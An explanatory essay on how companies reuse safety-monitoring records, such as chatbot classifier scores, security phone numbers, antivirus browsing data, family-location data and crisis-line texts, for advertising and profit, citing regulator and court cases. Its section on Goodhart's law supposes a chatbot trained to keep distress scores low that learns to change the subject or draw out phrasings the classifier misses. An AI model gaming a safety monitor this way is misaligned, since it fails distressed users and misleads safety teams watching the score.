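# When safety monitoring is reused to drive engagement and advertising

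## What safety monitoring collects and what counts as repurposing it

Safety monitoring is the collection and analysis of records about an online service's users, or about an AI system's behaviour, to protect people and catch misuse. Social networks, family-safety apps and AI chatbots rely on it. The records include logs of what people type and do, contact details such as phone numbers, data about how people use a product, and scores that software gives to messages or accounts. *Oversight data* is the collective name for these records.

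Many companies that hold oversight data also sell advertising or subscriptions, and that data would help them do so. For example, a phone number that protects an account from thieves also lets an advertiser identify the account's owner. *Repurposing* means using oversight data, or the software that produces it, for a goal other than the original one. Users may object to this on privacy grounds. It can also make users less safe, because people who expect a safety system to serve advertisers have reason to avoid it or give it false information.

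### The path of a message

A person using the free version of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, might write that they have lost their job and cannot see the point of going on.

The service records the context of a user's messages as well as the text. According to OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), log data include the user's internet address, browser settings and the time of the request, while usage data include the features people use and the content they look at. The account also holds a name, contact details and a date of birth. The service's first record of a piece of text therefore ties it to an account, a device, a rough location and a time.

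Next, one or more safety classifiers process the text and produce a set of scores for the message. A safety classifier is a model that scores content, or a user, for a risk such as abuse, distress or being under age. OpenAI offers one to outside developers, and its guide for them, *Moderation*, includes a sample of the output. The classifier covers thirteen categories. For each, it returns a yes-or-no flag and a number between 0 and 1 for the model's confidence that the content belongs in that category. In the sample, a frame from a war film gets 0.86 for violence, 0.38 for graphic violence and less than 0.001 for self-harm intent. The self-harm intent category covers content in which the speaker is harming themselves or means to, so a high score there describes the person as well as the text. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals, not as automatic blocking decisions, and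 suggests using them for logs, audit trails and queues for human review.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists ChatGPT's monitoring tools, which include classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, a technique that compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known harmful files. When these tools flag something in a conversation, a trained reviewer examines it alongside the surrounding conversation and any relevant behaviour over time. The reviewer may dismiss the case, find a violation or pass it on for closer investigation, and each outcome attaches a human judgement to the account. OpenAI also tries to stop banned users from opening new accounts, which requires keeping some information that identifies them.

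OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes another record that signs of distress can produce, the *safety summary*. A model trained for safety reasoning writes these short factual notes about earlier warning signs that may matter in a later conversation. The company keeps them for a limited time, uses them only where they bear on a serious safety concern, and does not intend them for general personalisation. In more than 4,000 internal evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. A slightly inaccurate note does little harm if it makes a chatbot more careful, but it could do more if it were used in a marketing profile.

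How long a company keeps data depends on the type of record. When a user deletes a chat, OpenAI removes it within 30 days, unless it has already de-identified the text for training or has safety, security or legal reasons to keep it. It may also keep content from banned accounts. For developers who build on its models, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs, for up to 30 days by default. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives the periods for the rival chatbot Claude. Anthropic removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, but if automated systems flag a chat as a breach of the usage policy, it may keep the text for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven. The scores can therefore remain for five years after the text is deleted, and during that time nobody can check whether the classifier was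 right.

### Who else wants the records

Advertising is an obvious second use for the data that safety monitoring collects. OpenAI shows ads to people on its Free and Go plans, and in Europe, with their consent, it selects those ads using past chats, the current chat and the ads a person has hidden or clicked on. The company's published table of data uses lists account information, user content, usage data and device information both for personalised ads and for preventing fraud and misuse. The message about the lost job could therefore be used to identify a person at risk and also to identify someone who might want a loan or a training course. The table does not list classifier scores for either purpose.

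Ranking systems, which decide what order people see things in, can also use safety judgements alongside measures of engagement. According to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), the order of posts in its Explore feed of user-published content depends on how recent a post is, how many likes it has and whether it complies with the law and the company's rules.

Flagged text is unusually informative for training models. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* let the company use flagged conversations to train models for its Trust and Safety team. A later version, which the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas reproduces, covers "model improvement" for detecting harmful content, enforcing policies or advancing AI safety research, and applies even to users who have opted out of training. The purpose is still safety, but the later wording leaves more room for interpretation.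 Much training also uses a reward signal, a number that rates each of the model's answers, to make highly rated answers more likely. A company can include anything it can measure in that number, such as a safety score or a user's thumbs-up.

Product teams want the records for experiments such as A/B tests. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to different versions of the product and compares the groups on a metric, often user retention (the share of users who come back).

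Reusing safety data takes little extra work because someone has already built the logging, paid for the storage, defined the harms and trained a classifier on labelled examples. A new use may need only a permission and a database query. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, recalls an earlier example, the "database matching" of the 1980s. An agency could compare a list of welfare recipients with a list of federal employees to find people who were wrongly claiming benefits. Each list had its own use, and comparing them produced a fact that neither contained. The practice alarmed the US Congress enough that it passed a law on computer matching in 1988.

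### Four things a company can reuse

"Safety data" is too coarse a term for what follows, because the thing that crosses from safety to commerce may be any of these:

1. An identifier, such as a phone number, an email address or a device number. It reveals little by itself. Its value is that other databases contain the same one, so it connects a person's records across companies.
2. A raw log, meaning the text of a chat or the list of actions a user took. Nobody has to decide in advance what a log is for. An analyst can return to it years later with a question that did not exist when the user typed.
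3. A classifier's score. This is a conclusion that software has already drawn, and it travels easily, since a column of decimals does not look like a private conversation.
4. The classifier itself. A company can run it on new content for a new purpose without touching a single old record.

Nissenbaum's "data food chain" offers a way to think about scores. It places inferred data above the data it is drawn from, as when a welfare fraud case is built from two ordinary lists. She asks whether the rules people accept for the lower data are enough for what others infer from it. The user in the example chose to send a message but did not choose to declare a probability of self-harm. Stored scores can also become outdated. OpenAI warns developers that it plans to keep upgrading its moderation model and that rules built on particular scores may need recalibration, so a 0.7 stored two years ago may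 not mean what 0.7 means today.

Reuse of the classifier is the hardest of the four to prevent by deleting data. A company could erase every log and score and still have a working distress detector that it could run on new messages.

### Three grades of evidence

Claims about repurposing range from court findings to guesses, and every case in the sections below belongs in one of three grades.

*Documented reuse* is repurposing that has been shown by a regulator, a court, an experiment or the company's own admission. Twitter's use of security phone numbers to target advertising is an example. In *disclosed shared use*, a company openly states that one system or body of data serves both safety and a commercial goal. OpenAI's table does this by listing user content under both misuse prevention and personalised ads. *Feared reuse* is technically possible and predicted by critics, but nobody has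 shown that it happened. An advertising system that picks ads by a user's self-harm score would be feared reuse until someone produced evidence of one. The grades describe the proof that a reuse happened, not its lawfulness, which in Europe depends largely on whether the new purpose is compatible with the old one.

Fear that data will be reused can do harm even if no reuse takes place. Kornweitz's *Change as a trace of dominant norms* describes one such case. The United Nations World Food Programme, which keeps a biometric database of people who receive food aid, announced a partnership with the American data-analysis firm Palantir. Red Crescent workers who helped run food aid in Syria feared that the Assad government would think they were supplying data to American agencies and would retaliate. According to the Programme, Palantir had no access to the database, but the workers' fear was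 still reasonable because their safety depended on what the government believed.

### Function creep, contextual integrity and Goodhart's law

Function creep is the usual name for the spread of a system beyond its original purpose. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, found hundreds of publications a year that used the term and none that analysed it, and proposed a definition: "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity". "Imperceptibly" is the important word because each step looks like a small extension of the last, and by the time anyone notices that the system does a different kind of thing, it is too late to argue about the change. Kornweitz objects that this definition treats creep as an exception, when the makers of such systems build them to be adaptable and should expect repurposing as normal. The ease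 of reuse supports this objection. Koops's definition still helps distinguish a change that a company announces and defends from one that it lets happen, though a change disclosed in a line of a privacy policy falls somewhere between the two.

Contextual integrity is the theory that privacy means information flows in ways that fit the setting it came from. Nissenbaum (2004) set it out in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, opposing the idea that information is simply either public or private. Describing a flow means specifying five things: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and on what terms it passes (in confidence, say, or for sale). A patient who tells a doctor about an illness loses no privacy. If the doctor tells an advertiser, the recipient and the terms have changed, and the flow is suspect. It is not automatically wrong, because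 new flows may serve people well, so judging it also involves considering interests, wider values and the purpose of the setting. Nissenbaum points out that patients who fear leaks may lie to their doctors or stay away, which defeats the purpose of medicine. The same reasoning applies to a chatbot that people confide in.

The theory is harder to apply to reuse inside a single company. If the recipient is "OpenAI" both before and after, all five items may stay the same even though the data has moved from a safety reviewer to an ad system. One can describe the two teams as different recipients, but a company's lawyers may prefer not to. Nissenbaum's collaborator Anupam Datta has urged her to add a sixth item, use, and she writes that she is increasingly persuaded. In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, Diamantis criticises the theory more harshly, arguing that if courts adopted it as a legal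 standard, its complexity would favour well-funded companies that are often in court over the individuals who sue them. Even if that prediction is correct, the theory can still be a good tool for describing what changed.

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The harm comes from optimisation pressure, the push from training or product decisions towards whatever improves a chosen metric. Suppose a company trains its chatbot to keep distress scores low. The model might learn to comfort people, but it might also learn to change the subject or draw out phrasings that the classifier misses. The score would fall in each case, and a safety team monitoring it would see an improvement. An ad system that uses the score without trying to change it doesn't directly create this pressure,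 but there is a danger that users will find out and stop writing what they mean.

### The case for reuse

A company that banned all reuse would sometimes have to collect more data. OpenAI estimates users' ages from data it already holds, such as account details and usage, to give them an age-appropriate experience. Asking everyone for an identity document instead would create a new store of sensitive records that could be stolen. When two teams need the same fact, sharing one copy avoids having to collect and protect it twice.

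Safety teams also depend on data from the ordinary operation of the product, partly because they detect stolen accounts by looking for departures from normal behaviour. OpenAI's table lists nine types of data for preventing fraud and misuse, against four for personalised ads. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude*, the company's safety team includes specialists in product and data science as well as enforcement and threat intelligence, so a strict separation between safety and product would split the team.

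Some repurposing is good. Kornweitz cites a study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues of software that scored patients' health risks. The software used the cost of past care as a stand-in for need, and because less money is spent on Black patients, it rated them healthier than equally sick white patients. The researchers found this by using the system for a purpose its designers had not planned. Nissenbaum likewise accepts that, to contain a disease, doctors may have to give patients' information to public health officials against the patients' wishes.

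In most of these examples, product data is reused for safety, or data collected for one protective purpose is reused for another. They lend much less support to reusing safety data for sales. The argument that reuse reduces collection also holds only if the company would otherwise have gathered the same data twice. If advertising revenue gives the company a reason to keep its safety logs longer, or to ask for a phone number it could have done without, reuse leads it to collect or keep more data.

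## Security phone numbers and email addresses used to target advertising

Facebook and Twitter both asked users for phone numbers to protect their accounts, then let advertisers use those numbers to reach the same people. Both companies have admitted this, so the reuse is documented. The cases are also simple, because the only safety data reused for advertising was an identifier.

Some of the phone numbers came from users who had turned on two-factor login. It requires a password and then a code texted to the user's phone, so a thief who has only the password cannot get in.

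### How customer-list matching works

Customer-list matching lets an advertiser show ads to people whose contact details it already has. Facebook calls its version custom audiences and Google calls its version Customer Match, and the method has since become available for ads in ChatGPT. Gizmodo's *Facebook Is Giving Advertisers Access to Your Shadow Contact Information* gives the examples of a clothing shop reaching past customers and a casino making offers to people it suspects of having a gambling addiction.

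On Facebook the process runs as follows.

1. The advertiser assembles a list of phone numbers or email addresses. According to Fleishman (2018), in *Facebook Can Target Your Phone Number for Ads*, these may come from its own sales or from data brokers, companies that sell and lease such lists.
2. Software hashes each entry before the upload, which means turning it into a code of fixed length. The same phone number always produces the same code, and nobody can work backwards from the code by calculation.
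3. Facebook compares the codes with the contact details on its users' accounts.
4. It groups the matching accounts into an audience. The advertiser learns roughly how many people are in it, but not who they are.
5. The advertiser bids to show ads to that audience.

Hashing protects the list less than it seems to. Possible phone numbers are few enough that a computer can hash all of them and look up any code in the results. The usual defence is to add random text, called a salt, before hashing, but Facebook did not use one. Hashing also only hides the number and has no bearing on why the platform holds it.

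A phone number given for security can be used to target ads when Facebook compares an advertiser's customer list with its account records. Suppose a woman has never put a phone number on her profile but gives Facebook one for two-factor login. When a shoe shop uploads its customer list, the matching program searches for accounts with the same phone numbers and finds hers. If her record doesn't show why she supplied the number, the program can't exclude it. She sees an ordinary shoe ad and has no reason to connect it with her login settings.

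Security numbers are also unusually good for matching, because the user has proved that the phone is theirs by typing in a code.

### The audit of Facebook

Venkatadri, Lucherini and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating sources of PII used in Facebook's targeted advertising* (PII is personally identifying information), found a way to test for this reuse from outside the company. They used an estimate, which Facebook showed to every advertiser, of how many daily active users an uploaded list had matched. In principle, one could upload a list, add a single phone number and see whether the estimate went up.

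The researchers worked out that Facebook obscured the estimate by rounding the true count to a multiple of two, adding random noise from a range of 20 values, and rounding the result to a multiple of ten. The system derived the noise from the uploaded list, so uploading the same list again gave the same estimate, and averaging repeated results could not remove the noise.

The researchers got around this by changing the list without changing the people on it. They created 50 extra lists, each containing one invented Italian phone number with too many digits to be real. Adding these to the main list two at a time gave 1,225 versions with the same true count but different noise. They then looked for a main list whose true count was at the edge of a rounding step, so that one more matching person would raise the rounded count by two. Since the noise covered 20 values, a rise of two should move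 about a tenth of the estimates, or 123 of the 1,225, out of the lowest bracket. Random variation had changed the number of estimates in that bracket by no more than 60, so the researchers treated a drop of more than 90 as a match. The method gave the right answer for invented contact details and for five of the researchers' own.

For the experiment, the researchers bought SIM cards and discarded any number that already matched a Facebook user. They gave each remaining number to Facebook through only one route and checked daily whether advertisers could target it. They tested some email addresses the same way.

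| How Facebook could obtain the contact detail | When advertisers could target it |
|---|---|
| User adds a phone number or email address to a profile and verifies it | Within 6 days |
| User gives a phone number to the Messenger app | After 9 days |
| User gives a phone number or email address for alerts about new logins | After 17 days |
| User gives a phone number for two-factor login | After 22 days |
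| Someone else uploads an address book containing the number | Within 36 days |
| User gives a phone number to WhatsApp, which Facebook owns | Not within a month |
| Advertiser uploads an unknown email address beside a known one | Not within a month |

The account had the strictest privacy settings available in every test except the first, and these did not stop the reuse. Profile details that the user had not verified still could not be used to target advertising after a month, which fits the idea that verification makes a number valuable.

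As a final check, Venkatadri and colleagues bought ads aimed at the security numbers, bidding four times the default price, and saw some of the ads on the matching accounts. Fewer than half of the different ads appeared, so a researcher who relied only on seeing ads could easily have missed the practice.

Each delay comes from one or two contact details on accounts belonging to three of the researchers, so the delays are not averages. The audit showed that security numbers could be used to target advertising, which Facebook then confirmed, but it could not show what share of all security numbers Facebook used in this way.

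Facebook first closed the researchers' bug report. Its security team did not consider it a vulnerability that someone could tell a number belonged to some Facebook account, and called the risk "extremely low". When Gizmodo asked about the findings in September 2018, Facebook did not dispute them. A spokesperson defended the practice as a way of giving people "a more personalized experience" with more relevant ads, and pointed out that users could set up two-factor login without a phone number, which had been possible for only four months.

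Facebook also stopped showing the estimates for uploaded lists, after the same researchers reported that these estimates could leak facts about users. This fixed a privacy problem but removed the tool the researchers had used to discover the reuse. The researchers thought they could adapt their method to another figure that Facebook still published.

### The 2019 Facebook order

In July 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection regulator, announced a settlement with Facebook that included a $5 billion penalty. Phone numbers provided for security were a small part of the case, which mainly concerned Facebook's sharing of data about users' friends with outside app developers.

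According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019), filed on the FTC's behalf, from November 2015 to March 2018 Facebook told people who turned on two-factor login in its mobile app that it needed their phone number to text them security codes. Neither that screen nor the path to it mentioned advertising. The website gave slightly more detail. Venkatadri and colleagues recorded a version that listed password resets, finding friends, text-message updates "and more", with "and more" linked to Facebook's general data policy. It also promised, "Only you will see your number." That was accurate, since matching does not reveal the number to advertisers, but few people would have understood from it that advertisers could use the number.

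The $5 billion penalty was for breaking a 2012 settlement, not for this practice. The charge about phone numbers rested on the general law against deceptive practices, and Bloomberg Law's *Twitter Agrees to Pay $150 Million to Settle FTC Data Probe* (2022) explains that the FTC cannot fine a company for a first violation.

FTC (2019) announced that Facebook could not use phone numbers for advertising if it had obtained them for a security feature, but the actual restriction is narrower. The restriction in the FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020), issued after a court had approved the settlement, covers only numbers that Facebook obtained before the order took effect. Later numbers fall under the order's general ban on misrepresentation, which would seem to let Facebook use them for advertising if it disclosed this properly. The restriction also does not cover email addresses,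 although the audit had found that advertisers could target an address given for login alerts.

The order covers phone numbers that Facebook has identified as security numbers "through its source tagging system", so by the time of the settlement Facebook had records of where its phone numbers came from. An inability to tell security numbers from others therefore probably does not explain their use in advertising. However, the order does not give the date when the tagging began, and the matching program may not have been able to read the tags. For a label to prevent reuse, the system that matches customer lists must be designed to exclude the labelled numbers.

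### Twitter

Twitter's case involved more people and more kinds of security data. The company's Tailored Audiences advertising product matched an advertiser's own list against the phone numbers and email addresses that Twitter held. Its Partner Audiences product did the same with lists from data brokers such as Acxiom and Datalogix.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, and Other Equitable Relief* (2022), Twitter collected phone numbers and email addresses for security from May 2013 to September 2019 without adequately disclosing that it also used them for advertising. More than 140 million users supplied these details during that period. Twitter began matching email addresses for advertising in January 2014 and phone numbers in September 2014.

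Most of the people affected had to give Twitter a phone number or an email address to regain full access to their accounts. About 104 million did so because Twitter had asked them to re-authenticate, which it might do after detecting suspicious activity or if it suspected that an account belonged to someone it had already banned. Another 37 million gave a number or an email address so that they could recover their account if they lost the password. Only about 2 million gave a phone number for two-factor login, although news coverage tended to treat this as the main story.

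This makes Twitter a closer parallel to the monitoring of AI systems than Facebook is. When Twitter's detection system flagged an account, the company demanded more data from the user, then used that data to help advertisers target ads. Users flagged by mistake would also have become easier to target.

Twitter had agreed in a 2011 settlement with the FTC not to misrepresent how it protected users' private information. That agreement allowed the government to seek a penalty this time, and Twitter paid $150 million, roughly a dollar for each person affected, or 5% of the $2.99 billion it earned from advertising in 2019 alone.

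The FTC described the settlement as banning Twitter from profiting from data it had collected deceptively. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2022) bars Twitter from using security contact details for advertising if it obtained them before the order took effect. Unlike Facebook's order, it covers email addresses. Twitter may still use a number that the person also supplied separately for another purpose.

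The order also requires Twitter to offer a secure way to log in that does not require a phone number. Before Twitter launches a product or practice that puts personal data at material risk, it must write a privacy review. The review must record the context in which Twitter will collect the data, which a phone number stored in a database does not show by itself. The order's examples of context are a security setting and a prompt reading "Get Better Ads!" The review must then set out any limits on use that follow from that context.

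### Whether it was an accident

Twitter itself disclosed the practice in October 2019. According to Axios' *Twitter to pay $150M for violating FTC privacy order*, the company said at the time that it had happened "unintentionally". The complaint alleges that Twitter "knew or should have known" that it was breaking the 2011 order. That wording covers neglect as well as intent, so it doesn't quite contradict Twitter's account. Twitter settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court decided whether the violation was intentional.

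It is plausible that the practice started "unintentionally". For example, a security team could add phone numbers to account records, and a year later an advertising team could build a tool that searches every contact detail in those records. The tool would then search the security numbers unless someone decided to exclude them, even if nobody had decided to exploit security data.

The word explains less well why the practice lasted more than five years, because Twitter had several good occasions to notice it. In June 2015, nine months after phone matching began, Twitter started asking users for numbers in case they lost their passwords. In November 2016 it certified that it followed the Privacy Shield rules for European data, which forbade using personal information in ways incompatible with the purpose it was collected for. In September 2018 Facebook publicly admitted to the same practice.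 The following month, MarTech's *Is Facebook the only platform using 2FA for ad targeting?* reported on an inquiry to other popular social networks and concluded that the practice was not common. Twitter kept using security numbers for advertising for almost another year.

Part of the reason may be that this kind of fault is hard to notice. Users complain within hours if login codes stop arriving, but they see nothing unusual when an advertiser's audience is slightly larger than it should be. The advertiser is pleased, and Twitter earns a little more. A company that waits for complaints will not find such a fault, so it needs a test that fails when a phone number given for security appears in an advertising audience.

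Twitter's explanation, if true, is not very reassuring, because it means that contact details were reused by default, regardless of the security team's good intentions. Facebook's case is worse in one respect, since the company defended the use as personalisation when the researchers exposed it.

### Effects on two-factor login

In its guidance for businesses, the FTC says it doesn't think as many people would have given Twitter their details if they had known about the advertising. Mozilla's petition *Tell Facebook this crosses a line* called the practice a threat to the security of the web. Both claims are reasonable, but neither the FTC nor Mozilla gave data on how many people abandoned or avoided two-factor login, and the audit did not test for this.

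The available figures on two-factor login date from before Facebook's admission, so they cannot show whether fewer people used it afterward. Engadget (2018) cited a 2017 survey by Duo Labs, a security research group, in which 28% of people used two-factor login and most of those preferred text messages. It also cited a Google engineer's statement in January 2018 that 10% of Gmail users had it turned on.

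Even with the companies' own data, it would be difficult to measure whether people became less willing to supply contact details. Facebook stopped requiring a phone number for two-factor login a few months before the story broke, so a fall in the number of people supplying one might only mean that they had switched to an app that generates codes. At Twitter, locked-out users who distrusted the company could not refuse to give contact details and keep using their accounts. Some would have given up the account, and others might have entered an old number or a throwaway email address. Twitter would then have recorded a successful security check, but the contact detail would have been of little use if the person later needed to recover the account.

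## Protective apps and a crisis line that reused their records

An antivirus program, a location app or a crisis line may hold records far more revealing than a phone number, such as the pages a person has read, the places they have been or what they wrote when they were thinking about suicide. At four services that people used for protection, people in the organisation arranged for someone else to use such records. That makes these cases hard to explain as unintentional, which is how Twitter described its advertising use of security phone numbers.

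### Avast and Jumpshot

Avast makes antivirus software and browser extensions that warn people about dangerous websites. The software needs a web page's address to check the page. According to the FTC's *Complaint* against the company, Avast collected the addresses of the pages people visited, their search queries and the values of cookies that other companies had placed on their computers.

Avast advertised its extensions as a way to block "annoying tracking cookies that collect data on your browsing activities", although the extensions recorded more than ordinary cookies could. On the download page for its desktop software, it offered to get rid of "hackers making money off your searches". Until October 2018, it said in its privacy policy that it collected browsing data only to trace the source of malware infections.

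In 2013 Avast bought Jumpshot, a rival antivirus company, and early the next year relaunched it as a data-analysis business. From then until January 2020, Jumpshot sold Avast users' browsing records to more than 100 customers, including advertising companies, investment firms and data brokers, and took in tens of millions of dollars. One product listed every web address a person clicked, and another gave the price, brand and seller of each purchase. Most of the products attached a permanent code to each browser, so a buyer could follow the same person from site to site for years.

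Some contracts were for advertising. In December 2017 the advertising group Omnicom agreed to pay about $2 million a year for records of every click made by half of Jumpshot's users in six countries. The contract let Omnicom match Jumpshot's codes to those of Neustar, a data broker, and so combine the browsing records with other information about the same people. Lotame, another data company, agreed to give Jumpshot a share of what it earned from targeting ads with the data. Other sales were for market research. For example, an investment firm bought records of clicks on the website of a company it was considering investing in.

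According to TechRadar's *Avast hit with multimillion-euro fine for GDPR failure*, the Spanish consumer group Facua credits the technology sites PCMag and Motherboard with exposing the sales. Google had banned the extensions from its Chrome store by December 2019, because the store's rules forbade collecting more browsing data than a product's advertised features required. On 30 January 2020, after the FTC had formally demanded information, Avast announced that it would close Jumpshot. Jumpshot had never deleted anything Avast sent it, and by then held more than eight petabytes of browsing records.

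Avast settled with the FTC in 2024 for $16.5 million, without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision* bans Avast from selling or sharing browsing data from its own products for advertising. Avast also had to delete the data it had given Jumpshot, along with any models Jumpshot had built from it. For each product, Avast must record who decided to collect browsing data, for what purpose, and which controls limit the data to that purpose. The order defines advertising narrowly, as promoting or selling things through other companies' sites and services, so an investment firm's use of the data to study a company's web traffic would seem to fall outside the ban.

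The FTC used the money to send 103,152 payments, averaging about $148, to people who had bought Avast's software and filed a claim. People who had used only the free version received nothing, though Avast had collected their data too.

The Czech privacy regulator separately fined Avast 351 million crowns (about €13.7 million) for sending browsing data to Jumpshot without a legal basis during at least two months of 2019. In September 2025 the Prague city court (Městský soud v Praze, 2025) upheld the finding that Avast had broken the law but cancelled the amount of the fine. The regulator had not properly explained its count of about 100 million affected users, even though it accepted that Jumpshot had other data sources. The court sent both figures back to the regulator.

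### Why Avast's anonymisation failed

Avast tried to remove users' identities from the data. The Czech Office for Personal Data Protection's *Decision*, which rejected Avast's appeal, describes a patented filter that examined the parts of each web address. If many users' addresses had the same text in a given place, the filter kept it. Text that appeared for very few users might be a name or an account number, so the filter could delete it or replace it with a word such as "private".

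The filter checked each address separately, but Jumpshot received whole browsing histories. Avast sent the browsing data with a code for each installation of its software. Jumpshot replaced that code with its own, which was always the same for a given installation. New data arrived at least once an hour, so the list of visits attached to each code kept growing.

A long enough list of visited pages can single out one person even if every page on it is popular. Suppose a database covers 100 million people and one in a hundred of them has visited a particular page. Knowing about that visit narrows the candidates to a million. If visits to different pages were independent, knowing about four such visits would narrow them to one, on average. People's browsing habits overlap, so it would take more pages, but Jumpshot had years of timestamped visits.

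Linking the list to a named person requires a second source of information. The regulator gives the example of an online shop that has a record of which customer put a certain item in a basket and when. If the shop buys browsing data, it can look for the browser that added the same item at that moment, then see which sites the customer visited before and afterwards. The regulator also cites a Stanford study in which researchers matched browsing histories to social media profiles and identified 72% of 374 people. Avast objected that the study used complete histories. The regulator replied that a partial history could be enough, and pointed out that Avast itself had written on Twitter, in a post it later deleted, that "it's very easy to identify you in an anonymized data set".

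Avast also relied on contracts that barred buyers from identifying people. According to the FTC, some contracts had no such ban. Others barred buyers from attaching details such as a home address to the data but let them attach other companies' tracking codes, and Jumpshot did not check whether buyers complied. The Office for Personal Data Protection adds that a private contract is weaker than a law, since outsiders usually cannot see or enforce it and the parties can change it.

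Avast says on a customer support page that it is not aware of any buyer who tried to identify individuals. That may be true, but Avast did not audit its buyers, so it would have had difficulty finding out. The regulator asked for a sample of the data before and after filtering, which might have shown how well the filter worked, but Avast did not provide one.

### Onavo Protect

Onavo Protect was a free phone app from two subsidiaries of Facebook's parent company, now called Meta. It provided a virtual private network (VPN), which sends a phone's internet traffic through an encrypted connection to the provider's servers. This prevents someone who runs a café's wifi from reading the traffic, but the VPN provider can observe much of it.

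The subsidiaries advertised the app with phrases such as "Helps Keep You and Your Data Safe". According to the Federal Court of Australia's judgment in *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Meta Platforms Inc* (2023), between February 2016 and October 2017 the subsidiaries collected data on which apps were on each phone, how long people spent in them and what they did there, as well as exact web page addresses and location information.

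Internal company documents described Onavo Protect as "a business intelligence tool" covering a sample of users about whom Meta could know "nearly everything they are doing on their mobile device". A social network cannot normally see how much time people spend in a competitor's app, but it can estimate this if enough phones use its VPN. Meta used anonymised statistics from the app for advertising and marketing, improving its products and developing commercial strategies. It could also combine a person's Onavo data with their Facebook account. The judgment describes these uses only in general terms, without specifying which products or decisions the data affected.

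The companies had disclosed this second use in their legal documents, but users saw a link to those documents only after downloading the app, unless they had visited a separate website. The 12-page terms of service did not mention that Meta would receive the data. Users had to open another ten-page document to learn that. The App Store listing mentioned that Onavo analysed "information about your mobile data and app use", but presented this as part of providing the protection.

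Australia's consumer regulator took the companies to court in 2020. The two subsidiaries admitted that their listings were likely to mislead people, and the court ordered them to pay A$20 million in total, or about A$74 for each of the 271,220 Australian installations. The parties agreed that the subsidiaries had not misled people deliberately, and the court dismissed the claim against Meta itself. The judge still called the conduct serious, partly because people who wanted such an app were probably already worried about privacy.

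### Life360

Life360 is an app that shows family members one another's locations on a map, and parents use it to keep track of their children. In December 2021, The Markup's *The Popular Family Safety App Life360 Is Selling Precise Location Data* reported that the company was selling the locations of children and their families to about a dozen data brokers, who resold data to almost anyone. The app had 33 million users at the time. The reporters' sources included two former Life360 employees and two people who had worked for location-data brokers.

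Life360 had disclosed in its privacy policy that it sold data with identifying details removed. But PhoneArena's *This popular family safety app will sell your location data to anyone* reports that some buyers received raw location data and that the company trusted them to obscure it. Raw location data is even easier to connect with a name than browsing records, because very few people spend every night at one particular address and every weekday at one particular school.

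Chris Hulls, Life360's founder and chief executive, defended the sales as an important part of the business that kept the core services free, including features he credited with saving lives. According to *Life360 app is selling data from millions of families, report says*, data sales made up about 20% of the company's revenue in 2020. If Hulls is right, some families had a safety tool they would not have paid for. But his defense does not explain why buyers needed raw data, or why families could not choose between paying for the app and having their data sold.

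After the report, Life360 said it would sell precise location data only to Arity, which analyses driving. Placer.ai, which studies visits to shops and other places, would receive only aggregated data.

Life360 has since found another way to earn money from its users' locations. The Capitol Forum's investigation *Life360* (June 2025) found that the company appeared to be building thousands of audience "segments", or groups of people for advertisers to target, from the places its users visited. It sold them through a marketplace run by LiveRamp, a data company that had also bought browsing records from Jumpshot. A company can build a segment by matching phones' coordinates to a map of businesses and grouping people who visit the same kind of place, such as car dealers. Advertisers could also choose Life360 users by age, gender and household income.

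When an app sells segments, the buyer doesn't get the trail of coordinates, which is an improvement for anyone worried about stalkers. But data from an app that people installed to keep their families safe still helps determine which ads they see.

### Crisis Text Line and Loris

Crisis Text Line is an American charity whose trained volunteers answer text messages from people in distress. Its reuse of those messages is the hardest of the four cases to judge, because most of it served people in crisis. The technology scholar danah boyd, a founding member of the charity's board, described the decisions from the inside. As boyd (2022), in *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective*, explains, the charity used the conversations in several ways:

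1. It stored them so that one counsellor could take over from another, or a person could return hours or days later.
2. Supervisors reviewed them to help counsellors and give feedback.
3. The charity drew on old conversations to train new counsellors.
4. When too many people texted at once, software analysed their first messages so that those in the most physical danger got help first.
5. Approved outside researchers studied conversations from which the charity had removed identifying details.
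6. Loris.ai, a for-profit company, received similar access to build tools for training people in business.

The first two uses helped the person who was texting. Training and triage used one person's messages to help another without explicit consent, but boyd argues that refusing to learn from the messages would have been unethical. The sixth use might benefit people who had no connection with a crisis.

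The charity started Loris partly to raise money. Foundations wanted it to find other sources of income, and technology companies sent it people in crisis without paying enough towards the cost. Insurers might have provided funds, but they wanted the data. Many other groups offered to buy the data outright, and the board refused under a rule that boyd described as "No selling of data, period."

Instead, the board let the charity's founder start Loris, and the charity kept a significant share of the company. Some board members hoped that dividends or a sale of the shares would pay for crisis work. boyd voted for the plan hoping that teaching more people to handle distress would leave fewer in need of a crisis line. The arrangement complied with the rule against selling data, but it gave the charity a financial interest in a business built on people's messages.

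The business also moved away from that hope. The BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship* reports that Loris used the data to develop AI that helps customer-service staff understand the sentiment in chats. This software might make staff kinder to an angry customer, but that is very different from reducing the number of suicidal people who need help.

Critics had objected before the story became national news. One of them, who wrote the petition *Ask Crisis Text Line to stop monetizing conversations as data*, wrote an open letter to the charity in 2021. According to this critic, boyd replied that August that the board had already considered the issue and that the campaign could cause harm.

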